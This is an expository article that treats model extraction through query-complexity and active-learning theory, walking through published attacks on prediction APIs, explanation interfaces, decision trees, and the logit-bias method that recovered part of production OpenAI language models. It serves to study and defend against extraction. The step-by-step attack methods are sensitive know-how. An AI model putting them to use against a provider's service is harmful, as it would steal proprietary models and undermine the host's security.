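# Query Complexity and Active Learning Theory as Tests of Resistance to Model Extraction

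## Copying a model by asking it questions

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by using its answers to chosen inputs. A company trains a model, keeps the parameters (the numbers set by training) on its own servers, and charges customers for each answer to an input, or query. Without breaking into the servers, a customer who saves enough answers can train a second model that behaves like the first, or in some cases calculate the parameters directly.

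Learning theory, which studies how much data a learning algorithm needs, has long analysed the same exchange in other terms. A learner tries to identify an unknown function by asking for its value at inputs the learner chooses, using as few questions as possible. Theorems in this field bound the number of questions needed. A theorem proving that copying a model takes more queries than any attacker could make would give the model's host better evidence of safety than many failed attacks. But a theorem's value as evidence depends on whether it sets a minimum or a maximum on the number of queries, and on what it counts as a copy.

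Security research on the subject began with spam filters. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how a spammer could send test messages to a filter to find one that gets through and is close to the intended spam, without copying the whole filter. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on commercial prediction services. With 650 queries to Amazon's service, they made a copy of a model that matched the original on every input they tested. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, by Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019; published at USENIX Security in 2020), then formulated the attack as a problem in learning theory.

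### The extraction experiment

Chandrasekaran and colleagues define extraction as a game between a server and an attacker. The server $S$ holds the hidden model $f^*$, which is assumed to belong to a set of functions $\mathcal{F}$ called the hypothesis class. One example is the class of halfspaces, or linear classifiers, each of which labels an input by which side of a hyperplane it falls on. The attacker $\mathcal{A}$ knows $\mathcal{F}$ but not $f^*$. An error measure Err, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a budget of $q$ queries are fixed before the game starts.

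In each round the attacker picks any input $x$ and the server returns $f^*(x)$. After at most $q$ rounds the attacker outputs a function $\hat f$, the copy. The attacker wins if $\mathrm{Err}(\hat f) \le \varepsilon$. An attacker carries out an $\varepsilon$-extraction attack of complexity $q$ and confidence $\gamma$ if, for every $f^*$ in $\mathcal{F}$,

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Err}(\hat f) \le \varepsilon \text{ after at most } q \text{ queries}] \ge \gamma .$$

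The probability is over the attacker's own random choices. The condition must hold for every $f^*$, so an algorithm that copies only one easy model in the class does not qualify.

The query budget can be converted into money. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per online prediction when Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared prices, so 10,000 queries cost one dollar. The game puts no limit on the attacker's computing time and allows inputs that no honest customer would send. It also assumes the attacker knows the model's class, which a real attacker may have to work out first. The server returns only the model's output. When that output is just a class name ("spam" or "not spam"), the attacker has label-only access. Tramèr and colleagues found that the services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence values as well, which make extraction far easier.

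### What counts as a copy

The game does not define Err, and researchers have defined it in several ways. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, order the possible goals from strictest to loosest. Exact extraction recovers the hidden model's parameters. Functionally equivalent extraction recovers a function that gives the same output as the hidden model on every input. Fidelity extraction aims for agreement with the hidden model on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Task accuracy extraction requires only that the copy give correct answers, whether or not they match the hidden model's.

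A toy lender shows how much these can differ. Its hidden model takes a score from 0 to 99 and approves anyone with 60 or more. Real applicants' scores are spread evenly from 20 to 79, and exactly those with 50 or more would repay. So the model wrongly rejects everyone from 50 to 59.

| Rule | Same parameters? | Agreement on all 100 inputs | Agreement on applicants | Correct on applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
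| Hidden model: approve if score ≥ 60 | yes | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Copy A: approve if 2 × score ≥ 120 | no | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Copy B: approve if score is 60 to 89 | no | 90% | 100% | 83% |
| Copy C: approve if score ≥ 50 | no | 90% | 83% | 100% |

Copy A fails only the test of identical parameters, which no attacker can expect to pass here, because doubling both numbers doesn't change any answer. Neural networks with different parameters can also give identical outputs. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), you can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's outputs. Jagielski and colleagues therefore treat functional equivalence as the hardest goal that makes sense for someone who sees only inputs and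 outputs.

Copies B and C each disagree with the hidden model on 10% of all possible inputs. Tramèr and colleagues call this share the uniform error. Their other measure, the test error, is the share of disagreements on inputs like those in the training data. Although C is the better product, it disagrees with the hidden model on one in six of these inputs, while B always matches it.

An attacker's choice among A, B and C depends on the motive. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes theft, where the attacker wants to stop paying for the service, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to learn the model's particular mistakes to exploit them. A thief would choose C, while a fraudster doing reconnaissance would choose B or A. A guarantee against one of these attackers may not cover the other.

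Fidelity is also the harder goal to reach by ordinary training. Jagielski and Papernot describe an experiment in which running the defender's own training procedure twice produced different models, because of random starting weights, random data ordering and small irregularities in the graphics processors. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the highest fidelity a copy reached when the attacker had all the training data and settings.

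Theorems about halfspaces often use another measure, the geometric error, which is the distance between the directions of the hidden and copied hyperplanes. It is convenient for proofs, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that it often has no direct correlation with the share of realistic inputs the copy gets wrong. A query count stated in geometric error therefore does not by itself give a count for any column of the table.

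### Learners, passive and active

The standard definition of successful learning goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. In the form that Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives it, a learner receives inputs drawn at random from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, each with its label $f^*(x)$. The learner does not know $\mathcal{D}$. It is a probably approximately correct (PAC) learner for the class $\mathcal{F}$ if, whatever $\mathcal{D}$ and whatever $f^*$ in $\mathcal{F}$, it outputs with probability at least $1-\delta$ a function $\hat f$ such that

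$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\hat f(x) \ne f^*(x)] \le \varepsilon .$$

In "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, "approximately" allows for some error because ruling out every rare exception could take exhaustive data, and "probably" allows for failure because any random sample can be unrepresentative. A PAC guarantee therefore covers fidelity on the distribution that supplied the examples.

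For a class with finitely many members, the number of examples that suffices takes three lines to derive. Suppose the learner simply outputs some member of the class that fits all $m$ examples. Any one member with error above $\varepsilon$ fits all of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Adding this up over the whole class, the chance that any bad member survives is at most $|\mathcal{F}|e^{-\varepsilon m}$, and that is no more than $\delta$ once

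$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With a million candidate models, 1% error and 95% confidence, 1,682 random examples are enough. With a trillion candidates, 3,063 are enough. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a large variety of possible models does little to protect the provider's real one.

There are infinitely many halfspaces, so $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ is infinite and the formula above is useless for them. Roughly speaking, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension takes the place of the logarithm. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules on a line that label every point from some $t$ onward "yes" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single input either label but can't label the left of two inputs "yes" and the right one "no".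 Halfspaces in $n$ dimensions with a free offset have VC dimension $n+1$.

A passive learner trains on random inputs, while an active learner chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. The rule on a line shows how much this choice can reduce the number of queries. Let $t$ lie between 0 and 1. An active learner asks about the midpoint, discards the half that cannot contain $t$, and repeats. Ten queries leave an interval shorter than 0.001. A passive learner with uniformly random inputs might output the smallest input that received a yes. Its error exceeds 0.001 whenever no input landed within 0.001 above $t$, and it needs 2,995 examples to bring the probability of that below 5%.

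In milder forms of active learning, the learner picks from a supply of naturally occurring inputs. In the stronger form, it may construct any input and ask for the label, a request that Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, calls a membership query. Angluin worried that human experts would struggle with such queries, since a program can hardly invent a realistic X-ray for a doctor to classify. This difficulty does not arise with a prediction service, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues model the attacker as a learner with membership queries. They observe that any such learner is an extraction attack with the same query count. A learner's query complexity is the number of queries it needs to reach error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

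The derivation above did not cover how to find a member of the class that fits the data. A search through $2^{1000}$ candidates may be infeasible even when the data suffice to identify the right one. An efficient learner is one whose queries and running time both grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Membership queries can reduce running time as well as the amount of data needed. For functions of $n$ bits that depend on only $k$ of them, Servedio reports no learner from random examples that is faster than brute force, which takes time of about $n^k$. A learner with membership queries can find the relevant bits by binary search and finish in time polynomial in $n$ and $2^k$.

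### Upper bounds and lower bounds

An upper bound is a proof that some learner succeeds with at most a given number of queries. The halving procedure proves one for rules on a line. A lower bound is a proof that no learner of a stated kind succeeds with fewer than a given number. Learning theory uses both to narrow down how many queries are needed, but they have opposite implications for a provider. An upper bound of 1,000 proves that someone can copy any model in the class with 1,000 queries, and later work can only reduce that number. It doesn't protect the provider from attackers who make fewer queries, because a better algorithm might need only 50. Only a lower bound can rule out such algorithms, including undiscovered ones, for the kind of learner it covers.

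Angluin's simplest lower bound shows how to prove a limit that applies to all learners. The hidden function returns yes on exactly one string of $n$ bits, like a password check, and no on all others. The proof uses an opponent who has not settled on the string and replies no to every membership query while at least two candidates remain. Each query removes at most one candidate, and every remaining candidate is consistent with all the replies. A learner that must be exactly right therefore needs $2^n - 1$ queries in the worst case, whatever its method or computing time. For 20 bits, that is 1,048,575 queries.

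The lower bound is true but irrelevant to an attacker who is content with approximate agreement. A copy that answers no to everything disagrees with the hidden function on only one of 1,048,576 inputs, and the attacker can write it down without making a query. More generally, Angluin shows that a number of random examples that grows only linearly in $n$ is enough to PAC learn this class under any distribution. The lower bound also depends on the form of the questions. If the learner can instead propose a set and ask whether it contains the hidden set, and receives an example of what it missed when it does not, one question reveals the string. An interface that returns more than a label can undo a lower bound in this way.

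An upper bound means that one learner works for every $f^*$ in the class, while a lower bound means only that every learner fails on some $f^*$, which may differ from learner to learner. The provider's model may not be one of those hard cases, so anyone claiming resistance has to specify which models the claim covers.

A failed attack doesn't prove either kind of bound. Ten well-chosen queries are enough to copy the rule on a line to within an error of 0.001, but the passive learner described above misses that target about six times in ten with 500 random queries. A provider who tested only the passive learner might wrongly conclude that 500 queries are too few.

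The "Budget Waste Lower Bound" in *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) has a narrower scope than its name suggests. The paper defends language models by steering suspicious customers toward true but useless facts, and the theorem gives a minimum share of queries that an attacker wastes on them. In experiments with GPT-4.1 as the victim, the defense reduced the copy's agreement with the original by 6.2% on average. However, the theorem covers only attackers who always ask next about whatever their copy finds most uncertain, and it assumes that the planted topics look at least as uncertain as the real ones. It sets no minimum number of queries for an attacker who chooses questions another way, such as from a medical textbook. Dai and Dong also report that the defense has a weaker effect on attackers who do not build their next query from the last response.

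Lower bounds that hold for all learners are much rarer than attacks. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge current theory insufficient to quantify the fundamental limits of extraction. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that the number of queries needed for complete extraction is unknown for many model classes.

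## Solving equations when the interface returns numbers

When a model returns a weighted sum of its inputs, the upper and lower bounds on the number of queries are both easy to prove, and they are equal. Take a model with two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b .$$

The attacker knows this form but not the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ or the offset $b$. The query (0, 0) returns 0.5. The zeros remove both weights, so $b = 0.5$. The query (1, 0) returns 2.5, which is $w_1 + b$, so $w_1 = 2$. The query (0, 1) returns −0.5, so $w_2 = -1$. The attacker now has the whole model and can work out that (3, 4) would return 2.5 without querying it.

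With $d$ inputs, the model has $d+1$ unknowns, and each answer gives one linear equation in them. So $d+1$ queries are enough if no equation follows from the others. Fewer are never enough for an exact copy, because $d$ consistent linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns have infinitely many solutions. After the first two queries above, for example, $w_2$ could still be any number. This lower bound holds against every learner, but it gives the provider almost no protection, because 101 queries are enough to copy a model with 100 inputs.

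Choosing the queries carefully doesn't help either. If the inputs are real numbers drawn at random, the $d+1$ equations are independent with probability 1, so a passive learner does as well as an active one. For the rule on a line, where each answer was only a yes or a no, an active learner needed 10 queries and a passive one needed 2,995.

### Classifiers that return scores

Most classifiers return a confidence score between 0 and 1, not the weighted sum itself. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, calculates the score $p$ from the sum by

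$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b .$$

The second formula undoes the first. If the toy model were a logistic regression, the three queries would return about 0.6225, 0.9241 and 0.3775. Taking the logarithms turns these back into 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before.

Tramèr and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of their two-class data sets and attacked it with exactly $d+1$ queries. The attacks took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy agreed with its original on all tested inputs, and the scores differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices at the time, the attack cost less than ten cents. The cost depends on the number of input features, not on how much data the owner paid to collect, so a provider who charges little for training and hopes to earn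 the money back through query fees is especially vulnerable.

With more than two classes, a common choice is the softmax model. Each class $k$ has its own weights and offset, and the model returns a probability for every class:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot x + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot x + b_j}} .$$

A softmax regression model trained on census data with 105 input features and five classes has 530 unknown parameters. Tramèr and colleagues solved the resulting system of nonlinear equations numerically, adjusting a candidate model until its probabilities matched those the interface returned. With 265 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs, and with 530 it agreed on all of them.

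Fewer queries would have been enough. The sum in the denominator cancels in the ratio $p_j/p_k$, so its logarithm is $(w_j - w_k)\cdot x + (b_j - b_k)$, which again gives a linear equation. The model's answers depend only on these differences, so 106 independent queries with exact scores determine them all.

This shortcut does not work for neural networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with 2,225 unknowns and one hidden layer of 20 units, trained on the same census data. About one query per unknown gave 98.68% agreement on test inputs, and five per unknown gave 99.96%. The numerical search can settle on a wrong solution that fits the query answers fairly well, so these are results from one attack, not proved upper bounds. Methods that recover some networks exactly work piece by piece and need a separate section.

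Sometimes the unknowns include training data, as in kernel logistic regression, where the model's formula contains some of the training examples. When Tramèr and colleagues solved the equations for such a model trained on handwritten digits, they recovered recognizable versions of the training images.

All of this assumes that the attacker knows which numbers go into the weighted sum. By default, Amazon's service sorted each numerical input into bins and gave every bin its own weight. Tramèr and colleagues had to find the edges of the bins before they could write any equations, so they changed one input at a time and searched for the points where the score jumped. With this extra step, copying a model of the census data took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

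### Decision trees and rounded scores

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, such as whether a size is above 40, and has no weighted sum to solve for. The tests lead to an end point, or leaf, which holds a class and a confidence value. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same answer.

Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence value to identify which leaf of a decision tree an input reaches. Suppose the attacker queries an input with size 50 and color red, then changes only the size, to 0 and to 100, and both new values differ from the first. The tree must therefore test size, and a binary search finds the thresholds, say 40 and 60. The attacker then varies the color while keeping the size fixed. Each new value reveals an unexplored leaf, and the attacker repeats the search from there.

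BigML also accepted inputs with some features left blank, and answered from the point in the tree where a missing feature stopped the path. An attacker could therefore start with an entirely blank input and uncover the tree from the top down. For a tree with 318 leaves, trained on tax data, this cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. Both versions of the attack copied the tree perfectly.

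The attack cannot reliably tell leaves apart by their outputs when several leaves return the same one. A tree trained on a survey about steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct outputs. The first version of the attack missed many of the tree's tests, so its copy agreed with the original on only 86.4% of uniformly drawn inputs. The version that leaves some features blank in its queries still reached 100% agreement on that tree, using 4,013 queries.

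Rounding the scores as a defense makes every equation slightly wrong, but in the toy logistic regression it barely moves the decision boundary. The scores rounded to two decimals are 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and solving with them gives an offset of 0.49 and weights of 1.95 and −0.98. These errors nearly cancel in the boundary, which moves from $x_2 = 2x_1 + 0.5$ to about $x_2 = 1.99x_1 + 0.5$. Rounding causes larger errors in the weighted sum when the score is close to 0 or 1. A rounded score of 1.00 means only that the weighted sum is above roughly 5.3, so an attacker does better with inputs that get middling scores.

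The experiments by Tramèr and colleagues on softmax models are consistent with this. Rounding the outputs to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to three or two weakened it, but it still did far better than their best attack using only labels. The attack on classification trees was more sensitive because rounding gives more leaves the same tag. For most of these trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. Trees that predict a quantity remained as easy to copy as before, since the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

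Withholding scores altogether is the stronger defense. It raised the number of queries needed to extract linear models about fiftyfold. The next section covers attacks that use only labels.

### Explanations as richer answers

A bank that refuses a loan may tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. This is a counterfactual explanation, the input closest to the applicant's own that gets the opposite result. It contains no score, but it can reveal much more about the bank's model than a score would.

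*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, by Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, gives exact query counts for linear classifiers. Suppose the toy model answers yes when $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5 \ge 0$, and "closest" means ordinary straight-line distance. The attacker asks for the counterfactual of (0, 0) and gets (−0.2, 0.1). This point lies on the boundary, because any point further across would not be the closest. The step from (0, 0) to it is perpendicular to the boundary, because the shortest way to a line meets it at a right angle. The point and the perpendicular direction determine the line, and the attacker needs one more, ordinary query to find out which side is yes.

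The same thing happens in any number of dimensions and for any distance measure that is differentiable away from zero. A ball growing around the starting point eventually touches the boundary. If the ball is smooth, only one flat surface can touch it there without cutting into it, so the point of contact determines how the boundary is tilted.

Some distance measures have balls with corners. One popular measure, the sum of the absolute changes to all features, has a diamond-shaped ball in two dimensions. With this measure, the counterfactual of (0, 0) is (−0.25, 0), where a corner of the diamond touches the boundary line. Many other lines pass through that corner without entering the diamond, so the attacker knows one point on the boundary but not the boundary's slope. The attacker can find the slope by collecting more points. Here, the counterfactual of (0, 1) is (0.25, 1), and the line through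 the two counterfactuals is the boundary.

Otto and colleagues prove that $p+1$ counterfactual queries are enough to determine the boundary in $p$ dimensions. Their procedure uses the first query to find the direction in which the counterfactuals move, then uses this direction to pick $p$ further starting points whose counterfactuals are sure to determine the boundary. $p+1$ is an upper bound, and the toy example needed one query fewer.

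A provider can also return a robust counterfactual, which lies a fixed margin beyond the boundary, so that a small change in the applicant's circumstances doesn't turn the yes back into a no. An attacker who knows the margin can correct for it, using an ordinary query to learn whether the starting point was a yes or a no and therefore which way to correct. With a differentiable distance, one robust counterfactual and one ordinary query are enough. Otherwise the attacker needs at most $p+1$ of each.

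These proofs require that the service always finds the exact closest point and that the attacker can enter any real number for any feature. Otto and colleagues point out that services often use approximate methods and that some features, such as a person's age, can't change. Either would break the argument as it stands. A weaker form of the attack could still work, but the proofs don't show how many queries it would need.

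For decision trees, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, describe an attacker who asks for the label at the center of a region and the closest point inside the region that gets a different label, called the counterfactual. If there is one, it differs from the center in some feature, and the attacker cuts the region in two at the counterfactual's value for that feature. If there is none, the whole region has one label and the attacker is finished with it. In their example on a unit square, the center (0.5, 0.5) has the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4), so the attacker first cuts at $x_2 = 0.4$, then repeats the process on each part. When no regions remain, the copy gives the same answer as the original on every input.

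To judge how efficient this is, they borrow competitive analysis, a method for problems in which someone must act before knowing the whole situation, such as a robot mapping an unfamiliar house. They compare the attacker with an imaginary rival who already knows the tree and only asks enough queries to confirm it. An attack is $c$-competitive if it never needs more than $c$ times as many queries as this rival. For a tree with $n$ distinct thresholds, $s_i$ of them on feature $i$, their ratio simplifies to

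$$\frac{2\prod_{i=1}^{m}(s_i+1) - 1}{2n+1} .$$

The product in the numerator is the number of cells in the grid that all the thresholds would form together. In the worst case, the attacker cuts the space into all of these cells. The denominator is the number of nodes in the smallest tree with $n$ tests. With five thresholds on each feature, the ratio is 71/21, or about 3.4, for two features and about 1.2 million for ten.

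Khouna and colleagues also prove that no other attack that works by cutting regions in two can have a better ratio. This lower bound does not apply to attackers who explore the space in other ways.

Trees trained in practice seem to be much easier to extract. On income and criminal-justice data, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues. It also copied random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, and the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest. But the attack requires an unusually permissive interface, in which the service returns the exact closest counterfactual within any region the attacker names. In the experiments, an optimization program took the place of the service.

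Some services explain an image classification by showing which pixels mattered most. The simplest way to compute such a map is to take the gradient, a list of how fast the output changes with each input. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) observe in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that one query reveals all the weights of a weighted sum, because its gradient is the list of those weights.

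An attacker needs fewer queries when the interface returns gradients, because a gradient with respect to $d$ inputs gives $d$ equations, while a score gives one. For networks with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU units, Milli and colleagues prove that on the order of $h \log h$ gradient queries are enough, under some conditions on the weights. An attacker who sees only output values needs on the order of $dh$ queries.

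For a linear classifier with 100 inputs, the counts are as follows. All of them are sufficient numbers, and they assume exact answers.

| What the interface returns | Queries that suffice |
|---|---|
| Score | 101 |
| Gradient of the weighted sum | 1, plus 1 score for the offset |
| Counterfactual, differentiable distance | 1, plus 1 label |
| Counterfactual, non-differentiable distance | 101, plus 1 label |
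| Robust counterfactual, differentiable distance | 1, plus 1 label |
| Robust counterfactual, non-differentiable distance | 101, plus 101 labels |

A provider who replaces scores with counterfactuals may therefore cut the number of queries an attacker needs from 101 to 2, or leave it about the same, depending on the distance measure. The provider probably saw the choice of measure as a technical detail.

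Explanations are a less reliable source of equations outside these simple classes. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 attacks and find no type of explanation that is always unsafe. In experiments by Milli and colleagues, a network for recognizing digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries for raw gradients, compared with 1,000 queries for labels. But in another attack in the review, scores for the importance of individual pixels did not help to copy image classifiers.

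### The last layer of a language model

Language models have far too many parameters for anyone to solve for all of them this way, but the same algebra can recover part of a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used it in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to recover the final layer of two commercial OpenAI models.

A typical language model converts a text into a list of $h$ numbers called the hidden vector. The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ to produce one number, a logit, for each of the $l$ tokens (words and word fragments) in the vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The hidden width $h$ is much smaller than $l$. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192 and $l$ is 32,000.

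The model computes a long list of logits from a shorter list of hidden numbers, so the logits can't vary freely. For example, if a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of two, and its final layer outputs the first hidden number, the second, and their sum, then the third logit equals the sum of the other two for every input. All the logit vectors therefore lie in a plane in three-dimensional space. In a real model with hidden width $h$ and vocabulary size $l$, they lie in an $h$-dimensional subspace of $l$-dimensional space.

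To find $h$, the attacker sends random prompts and collects the full list of logits for each. The first $h$ lists generally point in new directions, and every later list is a combination of earlier ones. Rounding errors make this only approximately true, so Carlini and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which measures how much the data vary along each independent direction. They estimate $h$ by counting the directions before the variation drops sharply to almost nothing. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 directions. The estimate was within one of the true value on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

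The same decomposition gives the attacker $W \cdot G$ instead of the final layer $W$, where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. More queries cannot remove all of this ambiguity, because the provider could multiply $W$ by $G$ and adjust the hidden vectors to compensate without changing any answer. The doubled threshold in the toy lender is the same obstacle on a smaller scale.

No commercial service returned full lists of logits, so Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to encourage or forbid a word. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five next to the token $R$ that was already the most likely. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that come back, and $z_i$ and $z_R$ the original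 logits, then

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B .$$

The softmax denominator cancels, as it did for models with several classes. Each query yields four logits, so the attacker works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time. Slightly more than $h$ tokens are enough to find the width alone.

OpenAI let Carlini and colleagues try this on five models available in January 2024 and confirmed that all the widths they found were correct.

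| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovers the final layer only for ada and babbage, using fewer than 20 million and 40 million queries respectively. For the other three models, it recovers only the width, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI asked that the two GPT-3.5 widths not be published.

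Carlini and colleagues recovered only the final layer, a small part of each model. It is not a copy in any of the senses of the previous section, because it can't answer a question without the layers that produce the hidden vector. They see no obvious way to recover those earlier layers, because they are not linear, and they know of no immediate practical use for the final layer. Still, a provider who had measured only how well copies agree with the original would have missed the leak.

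Carlini and colleagues told the affected providers before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Removing the bias option would stop the attack, but customers who use it to control what the model writes would lose that control. A milder restriction, forbidding biases and log-probabilities in the same query, makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

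The attack also works without log-probabilities. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until that token wins, and the bias required gives the difference between the two logits. The best version of this method takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the interface returns the top five log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues calculate that 3.7 is within a factor of two of the fewest queries possible when the interface returns only the chosen token.

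## Finding a decision boundary from labels alone

A service that returns only "yes" or "no" gives the attacker no equations to solve, so the attacker has to look for the places where the answer changes. For the rule on a line, where the answer is "yes" from an unknown point $t$ onward, binary search finds $t$ to within 0.001 in ten queries, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. A passive learner needs 2,995 random examples for the same accuracy with 95% confidence.

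The second number is the smallest $m$ for which the chance that all $m$ inputs miss the stretch of length 0.001 just above $t$ is at most 5%:

$$(1-0.001)^m \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2 .$$

In general, binary search takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries and random sampling about $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. A better passive learner puts its threshold halfway between the largest no and the smallest yes, which roughly halves the number of examples it needs, to 1,500. But reducing the error tenfold still takes ten times as many examples, while binary search needs only three or four more queries.

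These figures assume that real inputs are spread evenly along the line. If they cluster around $t$, a gap of 0.001 could contain most of them. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) points out that a learner who knows nothing about the distribution can't guarantee any accuracy on it, since all of it may lie between the queried points. An attacker with 2,995 unlabeled real inputs can solve this problem by sorting them and running the binary search over the sorted list, which determines every label in 12 queries. The resulting copy is as good as the passive learner's, whatever the distribution.

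### Halving the set of candidates

A similar search works for halfspaces. In a linear classifier with two inputs whose boundary passes through the origin, only the direction of the weight vector matters, so the candidates form a circle. Suppose the hidden direction is 70°. The query (1, 0) returns yes, which leaves the directions between −90° and 90°. The query (0, 1) also returns yes, which leaves 0° to 90°. Each input divides the candidates along the line perpendicular to it, so the best next query is perpendicular to 45°, the middle of the remaining arc. The input (−1, 1) is one such query, and it returns yes, which leaves 45° to 90°. Each query halves the arc, so sixteen queries in total leave an arc shorter than 0.0001 radians.

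The version space is the set of classifiers consistent with all the answers so far. With $d$ input features, it is a region on the surface of a sphere, and each answer cuts off a piece along a flat plane. The ideal halving algorithm would compute the region, construct an input that splits its area in half, and repeat. But after many cuts, the region has so many sides that its area is very hard to compute.

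Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, replace the region of classifiers consistent with all the answers with the largest ellipsoid inside it, which a standard optimization program can find. Any query perpendicular to the ellipsoid's center splits it exactly in half, because each candidate has a mirror image across the center that gives the opposite answer. Halving the volume isn't enough, because the ellipsoid can become a long, thin sliver, and the candidates at its two ends may still be very different classifiers. So among the perpendicular queries, the algorithm picks the one that cuts across the longest axis.

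In tests on random halfspaces in $d = 25$, 50 and 75 dimensions, the geometric error after $m$ queries was about $e^{-m/2d}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $2d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. For an error of 0.0001 in 25 dimensions, the method needed less than 3% as many queries as uncertainty sampling, a simpler method that queries a random point on the boundary of the current best guess.

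That rate comes from experiments. A cruder method has a rate that is easy to prove. Set every feature except the first two to zero, and binary search finds the direction of the hidden weights within that plane. Call this direction $u$. Then search the plane spanned by $u$ and the third feature, then the plane spanned by the new direction and the fourth, and so on for $d-1$ searches. The errors of the separate searches add up at worst, so each has to reach $\varepsilon/(d-1)$, and the total is at most

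$$(d-1)\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{2\pi(d-1)}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil .$$

For 64 input features and an error of 0.0001, this takes 63 searches of 22 queries each, or 1,386 queries. The total grows as $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, except for an extra factor of $d$ inside the logarithm. Every learner needs on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, so none can do much better. A boundary that does not pass through the origin adds one unknown, which the attacker can treat as an extra dimension if the service accepts very large inputs.

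Both methods control the geometric error, which is a poor guide to the error on realistic inputs. The sorted-list trick fixes this for halfspaces too. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) builds on an algorithm that finds the labels of any $N$ given inputs with on the order of $n\log^2 n\,\log N$ constructed queries, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. An attacker who uses this algorithm to label on the order of $n/\varepsilon$ real inputs (up to logarithmic factors) gets a copy with high fidelity on the distribution they came from, whatever it is.

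### Why every such learner is an attack

A short proof by Chandrasekaran and colleagues turns these learners into extraction attacks. Take any learner for a class $\mathcal{F}$ that uses membership queries and, for every hidden $f^*$ in $\mathcal{F}$, reaches error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ after at most $q$ queries. The attacker runs this learner on their own computer. Whenever the learner requests the label of an input $x$, the attacker sends $x$ to the server and hands the reply $f^*(x)$ to the learner. When the learner stops, the attacker outputs its function $\hat f$. The learner has received exactly the answers its guarantee assumes, so

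$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins}] = \Pr[\mathrm{Err}(\hat f) \le \varepsilon] \ge 1-\delta .$$

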